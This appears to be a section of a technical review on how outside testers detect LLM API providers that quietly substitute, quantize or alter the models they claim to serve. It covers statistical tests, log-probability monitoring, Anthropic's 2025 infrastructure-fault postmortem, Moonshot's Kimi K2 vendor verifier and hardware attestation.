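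Suppose the answer to a prompt is a single word. The reference answers "red" 80 percent of the time and "blue" 20 percent, while the service answers "red" 60 percent of the time and "blue" 40 percent. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.68, two from the service match with probability 0.52, and one from the reference matches one from the service with probability 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. The distance would be zero if both sources had the same probabilities.

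Two different sources can have a distance of zero, because the kernel treats each position separately. For example, if one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal frequency and another answers "red bus" or "blue car" with equal frequency, the distance is zero although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accepted this weakness because kernels that can distinguish all sources need far more samples.

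In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power, or detection rate, of 77.4 percent against altered models. These models were quantized or carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. The test was much weaker against 16-bit copies of 32-bit models. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every complete swap between model families and about three-quarters of swaps between certain Llama models.

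Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted a service if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and reduced the false-alarm rate to 1 percent. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

Whether a service passed depended partly on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed when the task was to continue Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on programming problems and general instructions. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of two companies that had disclosed changes that could affect outputs, in its case quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the researchers did not share their results with any provider before publication.)

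A failure also doesn't show that a service is worse. On the programming problems, the distance between two sources explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. But some failures were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

Researchers still use the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing would not certify a service, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

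### Providers that substitute only some requests

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent 20 percent of requests to an 8-bit copy, model equality testing did no better than chance. With smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit copy less than 20 percent of the time, even when the copy answered every request. Gao and colleagues had reported good results against 8-bit copies, so it is uncertain how well the test detects them.

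Other methods did worse. Programs trained to recognize a model's style could not tell 8-bit copies from originals, with accuracies close to 50 percent. Asking a model what it is reveals little, because a provider can instruct it to give a false name. Benchmark scores hardly differ between a model and its 8-bit version. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on the MMLU test, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent. A provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

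*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for the service provider to spot because it sends ordinary user questions, each only once. For each question, the tester generates 100 answers with the original weights, then scores these and the service's answer by how far down the original model's list of likely tokens each answer's tokens rank. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. Over 100 questions, about ten of its scores should fall in the top tenth, so a count of 25 would suggest that something has changed.

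Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with model equality testing, giving each test 100 requests to the service. They varied the share of requests answered by a substitute model from 0 to 100 percent and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. When the substitutes were 4-bit copies of three models, average power was 39 to 64 percent for the rank test and 21 to 63 percent for model equality testing. For 8-bit copies, neither test's average power exceeded 16 percent.

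The researchers also tested live services and found that a detected difference can be trivial. Model equality testing always flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model, while the rank test rarely did. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, model equality testing's rejection rate fell from 100 to 21 percent.

### Allowing for an honest provider's choices

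A provider can run the right weights but use a different temperature, discourage repetition or add a default instruction. All of these change how often each answer appears. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this problem by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. They measure the surprise of a token as the negative logarithm of its probability, and score each answer by

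z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / (standard deviation of the total).

Their test then takes three steps:

1. Find the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of an honest provider's settings, which tend to shift all answers together.
2. Count the answers with a score above 3 at that temperature.
3. Compare the count with the highest threshold needed for any of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which the tester runs on the original weights.

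For short answers from one Qwen model, the test flagged a service when more than 7 of 200 answers were unusual. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 ordinary services from independent providers. An audit with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows how often the test would flag a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but uses another model for 10 percent of requests.

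| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Models from another family are easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model can go undetected. The rank test and model equality testing had no power on short answers once Mei and colleagues adjusted their thresholds to accept the same honest configurations. They adapted both tests themselves, but the result makes sense because a test that accepts many settings must also accept small substitutions.

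The verdict depends on which changes the tester considers acceptable. The accepted configurations included weights quantized to 8 bits and 4 bits, and on short answers the test almost never flagged services that used 4-bit weights. It flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions, in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. A customer who objects to quantization but not to added instructions would need different thresholds.

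### Watching a service for changes

A test that compares a service with its own past does not need the original weights. It has to be cheap, though, because a tester must repeat it often. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the fact that some services return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this several times in each period. For each token, it averages the log probability in the earlier and later periods. The test statistic is

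S = average over tokens of |earlier average − later average|.

To find out whether S is unusually large, the method shuffles the responses between the two periods and recalculates it many times.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. Some were trained further, for as little as one step, and others had some weights removed or random noise added. In the table, accuracy is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. Costs are for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

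| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm most of these. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

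*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by finding very short prompts for which a service's first token varies between repeated queries at temperature 0. Two tokens are almost tied on these prompts, so even a tiny change in the model can make the service return the same one every time.

Suppose a model answers "A" half the time and "B" half the time. The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in one period's answers but not the other's. If nothing has changed, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so this rule often raises a false alarm. If the model now always answers "A", the rule misses the change only if all the earlier answers were "A" too, which practically never happens with 50 earlier answers. To reduce false alarms, the researchers average the size of the difference over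 five prompts.

This method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the closest text-only alternative needed $67 to reach 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, the researchers found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. According to Together AI's public list of changes, one occurred because the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. This confirms that the method can detect a real replacement, but also shows that a change need not be secret.

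This kind of monitoring does not show whether the answers got worse or what changed, because switching to a new chip can produce results similar to switching to a new model.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A service can also deteriorate without anyone replacing the model. In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic blamed three faults in the systems that run the model and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put odd characters or broken code into answers. The third, in code compiled for Google's TPU chips, affected the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

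Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. According to Anthropic, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the first correction to 2 September and the last, on Amazon's cloud service, to 18 September.

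A benchmark can miss a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of questions right, and a fault lowers this to 70 percent for 16 percent of requests. The overall score falls by only 1.6 points, while chance alone typically shifts the score on a 500-question benchmark by about 1.8 points.

Outside monitors would also have had trouble detecting the fault. Claude's weights are not public, and Anthropic did not provide log probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed services in March 2025, which leaves only methods that use text alone. A monitor that sends three requests for each of five prompts every day would have encountered the fault about twice a day when the fault was at its peak, probably too rarely to trigger an alarm.

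### Comparing vendors of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared other vendors' versions of the model with its own service. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports large differences in how well these versions handled tool calls, which are requests from the model to run another program, such as a search engine. A tool call must follow an exact format, so small errors can stop a task altogether.

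The test sends vendors a fixed set of conversations and reports two main measures. One is the share of tool calls whose contents follow the required format. The other is how closely the vendor's decisions to call a tool agree with those of Moonshot's own service, measured by

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of conversations in which both call a tool, b the number in which only the vendor does, and c the number in which only Moonshot does. If each calls a tool in 1,000 conversations and they coincide in 800, F1 is 0.8. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for outside testers, uses 2,000 conversations, half of Moonshot's set.

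Unlike a distance between distributions, this measures something customers care about. But Moonshot ran its November 2025 test at temperature 1, where some decisions would change between runs even on its own service. A vendor's F1 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the F1 between two runs of Moonshot's service.

A low score also does not imply that a vendor used the wrong weights, because an old chat template could lower the score too. A chat template is the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, advises using versions of the model with updated templates for the best results.

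Moonshot AI later expanded the test in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, adding images, long answers and programming tasks, and promised a public ranking of vendors. It also gives vendors early access to new models so that they can fix errors before customers encounter them. Early access should improve service, but vendors who know the test can prepare for it, so an independent tester would also want to use questions the vendors have not seen.

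### Evidence from the provider

All of these tests draw conclusions from a sample of answers. A provider that cooperates could offer stronger evidence by using cryptographic methods to prove that an answer came from particular weights. These methods are slow. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study cites a system that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

A faster option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3 percent less text per second, and users waited 16 percent longer for the first token. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider would have to publish enough about its software for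 others to check the certificate. A certified program can still contain errors, so software with Anthropic's TPU fault would have had a valid certificate and still given worse answers.
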